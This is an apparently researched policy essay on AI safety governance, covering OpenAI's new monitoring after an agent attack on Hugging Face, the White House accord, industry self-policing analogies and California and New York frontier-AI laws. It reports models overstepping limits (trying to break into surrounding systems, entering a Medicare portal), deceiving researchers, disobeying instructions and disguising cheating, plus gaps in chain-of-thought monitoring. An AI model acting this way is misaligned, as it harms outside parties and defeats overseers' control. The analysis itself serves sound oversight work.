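OpenAI began separating its research systems more strictly from the internet and one another. It also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, the requirement covered all tool use. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from the monitors is false. On June 27, staff had traced an alert to a real problem but let the test continue.

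The company also began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and wrote clearer rules on who can halt a test or approve its restart. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent.

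In a simulation based on the hardest exercises from the original test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement in the behaviour OpenAI had just learned to look for, but it is weaker evidence that Astra would avoid new kinds of misconduct.

The problem continued with OpenAI's next model. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, it had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to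 be much better at working without human help. Cancelling it meant giving up a nearly finished product, a greater sacrifice than adding a safeguard.

### The October dismissals

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company's investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

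The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work. To judge whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly, outsiders would need to know what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Staff had noticed signs of trouble in May and June that did not lead to a timely response. Whether or not OpenAI treated the researchers fairly, other employees who fear for their jobs may be less willing to press such a warning.

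OpenAI had also broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its biological and cybersecurity work into the teams that build the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reasonably argues that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while people who work closer to the models can act on them. But assessors who report to a product team may also feel more pressure to meet its deadlines.

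### Whether the changes lasted

The pauses ended before new rival models created much pressure to end them. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month. Freedman had predicted in August that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to check a model's alignment.

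OpenAI stuck to its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but by November 18, about seven weeks later, it had released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google had meanwhile released four models in seven weeks. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, ranked the latest of them behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI gave up one unsafe model without falling behind, so the episode does not show whether it would accept a longer delay if that meant losing the lead.

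The new monitoring is a better test of whether the changes will last, because OpenAI has to pay for it every time it trains or tests a powerful model. It was still in place in October 2026, when OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

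## The White House accord and industry self-policing

OpenAI's rivals did not have to match its new safeguards. On September 29, 2026, six American companies accepted a common standard when they joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

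### What the accord asks for

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
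2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how the layers could help. OpenAI had not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the hacking tests, which was a gap in the first layer. An internal checking team should have noticed this, and an outside auditor could have caught it if the team had not. The board committee would then have heard about it from people other than the executives who wanted the tests finished quickly.

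American companies already have a similar system for their accounts. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which made independent board committees responsible for hiring auditors. The act also created a public body to inspect auditors and introduced criminal penalties for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The accord copies the independent committee but has no inspector of auditors and no penalties.

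The accord also set no deadlines, did not require companies to publish their auditors' findings, and put no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan's race calculation suggests that safety audits without a speed limit would lower the risk only somewhat.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the leading companies already had controls like those in the first layer, and that these sometimes failed. The outside auditor and the board committee could therefore matter more than another promise to monitor models.

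### The arguments for and against it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that such complex models are very hard for outsiders to examine. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI. Those agencies can punish a criminal after an attack, but the accord was mainly a response to accidents during the companies' own tests.

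The speed at which AI changes is a stronger justification for self-policing. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete, and that consensus was hard to reach. Companies can update a voluntary standard without waiting for Congress. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also favoured working with AI companies over regulating them.

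The signatories disagreed on how much the accord achieved. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no conflict between innovation and safety, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used the same words. The accord's text allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

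Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race could reduce the danger. He pointed out that the American public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. The accord does little to correct this externality, because a company that ignores its auditor saves money.

A voluntary promise can still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. That could include a company that advertises an audit it never had. Trump left the commission out of his list of agencies.

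Private lawsuits put more immediate pressure on the companies, though they usually come too late to prevent a catastrophe. The plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that its models acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

### What the signatories have done since

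The first visible progress came on December 3, when the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on dates. Trump had announced the task force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company promised:

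| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

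The dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, since anyone can ask in January whether it has hired an auditor. But the promises are voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording on the board committee is also weaker than the rest. The companies only "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

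The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Those standards are also internal, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different standards. If an auditor finds that a company follows a weak standard perfectly, the public learns little about how dangerous its models are.

Common standards may come later, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop them. They could build on AIUC-1, a framework for AI safety audits that a start-up called AIUC released in 2025 after consulting several AI companies and more than 250 executives from large American firms.

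It is too early to judge whether the accord has reduced anyone's exposure. Anthropic had promised to give outside evaluators access before the accord, and OpenAI had added monitoring because of its own incidents, so neither change is good evidence that the accord works.

### A standards body for AI

Before the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a stronger form of self-regulation. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

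FINRA is a private organisation funded mainly by its members' fees, but federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. An expelled broker loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

An AI standards body without similar legal backing could test models but could not stop a company from releasing one. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. Industry funding would help the body get expertise that governments often lack, but it would also make the testers depend on the companies they test. FINRA has the same weakness, which is one reason a public agency supervises it.

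In Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that outside testers can find flaws but cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wanted agreed ways to measure safety, a channel for telling outsiders about failed checks, compulsory repairs and a clear division of responsibility. The accord divides responsibility among its four layers but has no such channel. Companies are asked to fix what they find, but nobody can compel them to do so.

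OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The bill would bind every covered developer, including those that did not sign the accord. Musk instead suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release.

### Why safety agreements can break competition law

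The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing incident reports or methods for testing models is fairly safe legally, because each company remains free to decide what to sell and when. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output and would make customers wait longer for better products.

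Good intentions may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and an industry could not exempt itself by claiming that competition was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar claim.

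Encouragement from the White House would not shield an agreement among AI companies from antitrust law. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials does not make an illegal agreement legal. The accord probably carries little antitrust risk as it stands, since each company is to check its own models. The risk would grow if the companies used their regular meetings on standards to discuss release dates or the size of training runs.

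This gives the companies a reason to avoid the measure that would do most to slow a race. Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle, and the Banks–Schiff bill would exempt cooperation on AI safety from antitrust law. An exemption that covers only shared tests and incident reports would protect cooperation that is mostly legal already. One that covers limits on development would make a common rule possible, but it would also let the largest companies agree on how fast their market should move. A government could reduce that danger by approving each agreement in advance and setting an end date.

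### Do large companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, connects these companies' warnings to cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which are eroding the American companies' commercial advantage.

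A safety rule can help large companies even if it is the same for everybody. Suppose a compulsory test costs $20 million per model. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on the test, while one with $200 million would spend 10 percent. If open-weight models could not pass the test because nobody can monitor a downloaded copy, large companies would face no competition from them.

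Established firms have used safety standards in this way before. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit (tubing that protects wires in buildings) wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and to vote at its annual meeting, and they won by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that this conduct was not immune from antitrust law.

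The danger can be real even if a company profits from describing it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, voiced similar fears. Neither stood to gain much from weakening a Chinese competitor. An expert named Horowitz told Axios' *AI+ Government* in June that the companies had good reasons for alarm but also economic incentives to advertise their models' abilities. Horowitz saw this as another reason for the government to be able to evaluate models itself.

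The charge fits the accord poorly, because the accord imposes duties only on its signatories and any added costs fall on them. The proposed standards body deserves more suspicion, because its tests could become a condition for selling AI in the United States. Small developers, independent researchers and officials should help write the tests, and the fees could rise with a company's revenue. Rules should also depend on what a model can do, so that a small company with a harmless product does not need an expensive test.

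### How nuclear operators policed one another

The American nuclear industry is probably the best example of successful self-policing. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators misread the situation. Little radiation escaped, but the accident destroyed the reactor and badly damaged public trust. The presidential commission that investigated it recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

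INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other operators, who spend around two weeks watching people work, checking equipment and questioning managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and discusses the result with the plant's leaders. It doesn't publish the grades, but it has let chief executives see how their plants compare with others, so a bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of peers whose opinion matters to them.

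A bad grade can also raise an operator's insurance premiums. The operator of Three Mile Island had $300 million of property insurance, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion. In 1980, operators set up a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. The mutual, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their INPO grades when it sets premiums. Its members have a direct interest in one another's safety because they pay for one another's accidents.

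Federal law also requires every other operator to contribute if an accident causes more harm to outsiders than the plant's own insurance can cover. The limit on this contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. The operators also feared that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public and regulators against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

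Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by around 2000. INPO was not solely responsible for the decline, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules over the same period and operators earned more from plants that ran without interruption.

Peer pressure sometimes failed until the regulator stepped in. Rees writes that INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the NRC shut it down after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis–Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC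 had caught the damage.

Nuclear operators could share safety lessons easily because most were regional monopolies that barely competed. Some states later opened their electricity markets, and Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no evidence that safety worsened at plants sold to companies in those markets. Competition alone therefore need not ruin such a system. But an electricity company gains little by being first, and an idle reactor earns nothing, so safety is often in its commercial interest. An AI company may gain much more from releasing a model months before its rivals.

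### How Boeing came to certify its own work

Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to Huamani and Chan that AI companies could measure success as airlines do, by punctuality and years without a crash. Aviation achieved its safety record through strict public regulation and open investigation of accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of letting a manufacturer in a hurry take over much of the regulator's work.

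Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet, in December 2010. In July 2011, American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing launched the 737 MAX the next month, putting new engines on an old design instead of developing a new aircraft. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) lists the financial pressure to compete with the A320neo among the main causes of the two fatal 737 MAX crashes that followed.

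The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could force the nose down repeatedly.

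Airlines wanted their pilots to fly the new aircraft without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the regulator's approval, so most pilots did not know the software existed. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within four seconds. The committee also found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to such a fault in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

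The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to stop this. But American law lets it delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) reported that the FAA had eventually delegated about 87 percent of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing. Key FAA staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, so nobody there could assess the whole system.

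Delegation also put the employees who did the checking in a difficult position. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but kept the aircraft flying, although its own analysis predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

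Indonesia's investigators found several causes of the first crash, including a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance, so competition was not the only cause. But pressure to match Airbus gave Boeing reasons to keep an old design, avoid extra pilot training and finish quickly, and delegation weakened the FAA, which should have objected. Liability did not prevent the crashes either, even though they cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the employees who certify aircraft on its behalf and banned manufacturers from interfering with them.

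### When insurers can make AI safer

The nuclear operators' mutual insurer gave them a financial reason to follow INPO's advice. An AI insurer might do the same for AI companies, but insurance can also make a company less careful because somebody else pays for its mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

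Insurance is most useful where other incentives to prevent harm are weak, as with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. It adds less for small product faults, which customers already notice.

Suppose an AI company worth $50 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. For $60 million a year, it could halve that chance. The precaution prevents $100 million of expected damage a year, so society should want it:

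| Company's insurance | What the company saves per year | Does the precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million, because it can lose only $50 billion | No |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Full cover at a premium that follows the risk | $100 million | Yes |

Insurance makes the company less careful in the second row and more careful in the third, because the insurer in the second row does not notice the precaution or does not reward it. An insurer that wants to prevent losses has to inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse cover when the danger is too great. It can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

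Trout also collects evidence that insurers often fail to discipline their customers. Some charge too little in order to win customers from other insurers, so competition among insurers can undermine the discipline they are meant to impose on AI companies. Others encourage customers to meet requirements only on paper, or to hide information that might help someone sue them.

Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, to cover a few major AI developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doubts that one would appear without a law requiring companies to buy such cover. He argues the law should focus on catastrophes instead of routine risks, and stop a company from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for AIUC, the start-up behind the audit framework. AIUC could benefit from compulsory insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

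The plan would still be hard to carry out. Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and one flaw shared by several members could cost more than the mutual can pay. If a permanent loss of control left nobody to make or pay a claim, insurance could help only through the inspections it paid for beforehand. The accord doesn't require insurance, but its auditors' reports could give a future insurer information that insurers now lack.

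### Which conditions the accord meets

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Boeing 737 MAX | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO and staff from other operators, plus the NRC | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA | The company's own team and an auditor it hires |
| Power to stop unsafe work | The NRC can close a plant | The FAA could refuse approval but lacked vital information | The company keeps the decision |
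| Who else pays for a failure | All operators, through insurance | Mainly Boeing, airlines and their insurers | Rivals may suffer from lost trust or stricter laws |
| Reward for being first | Small | Large | Potentially very large |

The accord most resembles INPO in that it has few members and they share a reputation. OpenAI's agents damaged trust in the whole industry, and an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island could damage it far more. Trout warns, however, that protecting a shared reputation is a collective action problem. Each company wants the others to be careful but bears the full cost of its own precautions.

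An independent auditor and a board committee should protect the accord from part of what went wrong at Boeing, where the company's own employees checked the aircraft. But Boeing still needed a public regulator's approval before it could sell the 737 MAX. No federal regulator backs the accord, although some states have imposed binding duties on frontier developers.

The signatories could become more like INPO without a new law by letting experts from the other companies join each audit and by sharing the results with all six boards. Musk's proposal for rivals to test one another's models is similar. Nuclear operators could open their plants to one another because they had few commercial secrets to lose. AI companies would have to let a direct competitor examine an unreleased model, and that competitor might profit from exaggerating the model's faults.

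## State AI laws and the dispute over federal preemption

The White House accord is voluntary, but three states have passed laws that bind frontier developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first such law, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Congress could override these laws through preemption, the principle that federal law displaces conflicting state law.

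### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

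- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. For each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, it normally sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Internal use matters because an unreleased prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

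SB 53 requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not set any particular safety standard, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California could therefore penalise Anthropic for breaking a promise in its framework, but not for rewriting the promise first, as the company did in February 2026.

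New York originally planned stricter rules, then adopted much of California's text. The main remaining differences are the deadline for reporting incidents, the penalties and the regulator's powers:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who has the most duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
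| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law. New York's new office can also write further rules, so the two states' requirements may become more different over time.

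### Incident reports and penalties

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack caused no such harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to make cheating look legitimate, so a regulator could argue that the attack was an incident of the fourth kind, but OpenAI could dispute that.

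Even a reported incident may stay secret, because the reports, which go to the Office of Emergency Services, are exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. These could show that incidents are becoming more common, but the Australian government would not have learned from them that OpenAI's agents had entered its Medicare portal.

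SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among these recipients, so it might not have protected Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR.

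The largest penalty in either law is New York's $3 million for a repeat violation. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, so it took in $3 million about every 23 minutes. California's $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue.

The penalties are also small compared with the cost of safeguards. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, from the research group Epoch AI. A safeguard that raised this bill by 1 percent would cost nearly $100 million a quarter, more than 30 times New York's largest penalty. The fines alone give a company little reason to accept an expensive delay, although a company can commit several violations and a public lawsuit by an attorney general could drive away customers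 and staff.

### How SB 1047 became SB 53

California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Myrow (2024) reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* that the bill would have required companies to test large models for catastrophic dangers before release. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire independent auditors and be able to shut their models down. The penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million if that computing power cost $1 billion.

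Competition was a large part of the case against the bill. OpenAI told Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, that the legislation could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

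Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, and he warned against curtailing innovation. He had earlier expressed concern about a chilling effect on open-source developers.

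Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener used its recommendations to turn SB 53 into a transparency bill. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from July 2025, describes the approach as "trust, but verify". The legislature then removed much of the verification. To address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), it:

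- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
- excluded models below the compute threshold
- took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic, however, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed a comparable federal or European agreement. The final law allows something similar for incident reports, but only if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict as California's.

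New York's bill went through a similar change after the legislature passed it in June 2025. It originally barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

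The companies also put money into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposed strict state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI regulation.

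Competition therefore affected these laws before they could change how companies compete. The duties that survived are mostly ones the leading companies already performed voluntarily. Making them compulsory still has some value, because a company can no longer stop publishing to save money or protect its image.

### Powerful models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models had advanced the frontier, so SB 53 may miss models it was written for.

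The answer depends partly on which training stages SB 53 and Kaplan's figure each count. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. Kaplan's figure apparently includes reinforcement learning too. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed this on social media. The two counts therefore appear to cover the same main stages.

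They could still differ for a model built on an older one, because under SB 53 the total keeps growing with each update. Here is an invented example:

| Stage | Operations added | Total | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Further training for an updated version | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

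If Anthropic counted only the operations added for each new version, some Claude models could be below the 10^26 threshold by Anthropic's count but above it by California's. The law also does not specify how to count operations when a small model is trained on a larger model's answers. The developer might have to count only the small model's own training, even though much of its ability came from the larger one.

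Anthropic would still be subject to SB 53 if it had trained even one model above the threshold. Kaplan's statement covered only "most" of its models, and Vladimir Nesov, who commented on backslashN's post, guesses that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But the duties to publish risk assessments and report incidents apply only to frontier models. For other models, SB 53 encourages incident reports but does not require them. Whistleblower protection is broader and covers employees of a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models.

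A developer has no duties under SB 53 if all its models are trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable they are. A heavily funded start-up with no product could train a model above that threshold and still avoid most of the duties, because its revenue is below $500 million. It would have to publish a basic report on each model and report critical incidents, but it would not face SB 53's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

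The gap grows as training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 cut the necessary computing power to about a third. A model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations to train would then take 10^26, and the law covers only models trained with more than that. Newsom raised a similar objection to SB 1047, but the law he signed uses the same compute threshold as that bill.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. A lower compute threshold would cover more harmless models along with the dangerous ones. A test based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but a developer may not know before training whether the law will cover its model. The law could instead cover every general-purpose model from a company that has trained at least one frontier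 model, which would close the gap for Anthropic but not for an efficient newcomer. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's limited approach but says its value depends on keeping the definition of "frontier" up to date.

### The executive order and Congress

Republicans in Congress tried to stop state AI laws before New York passed its own. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt by Republican lawmakers that November, described in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), also failed.

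President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The two main means of pressure are Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

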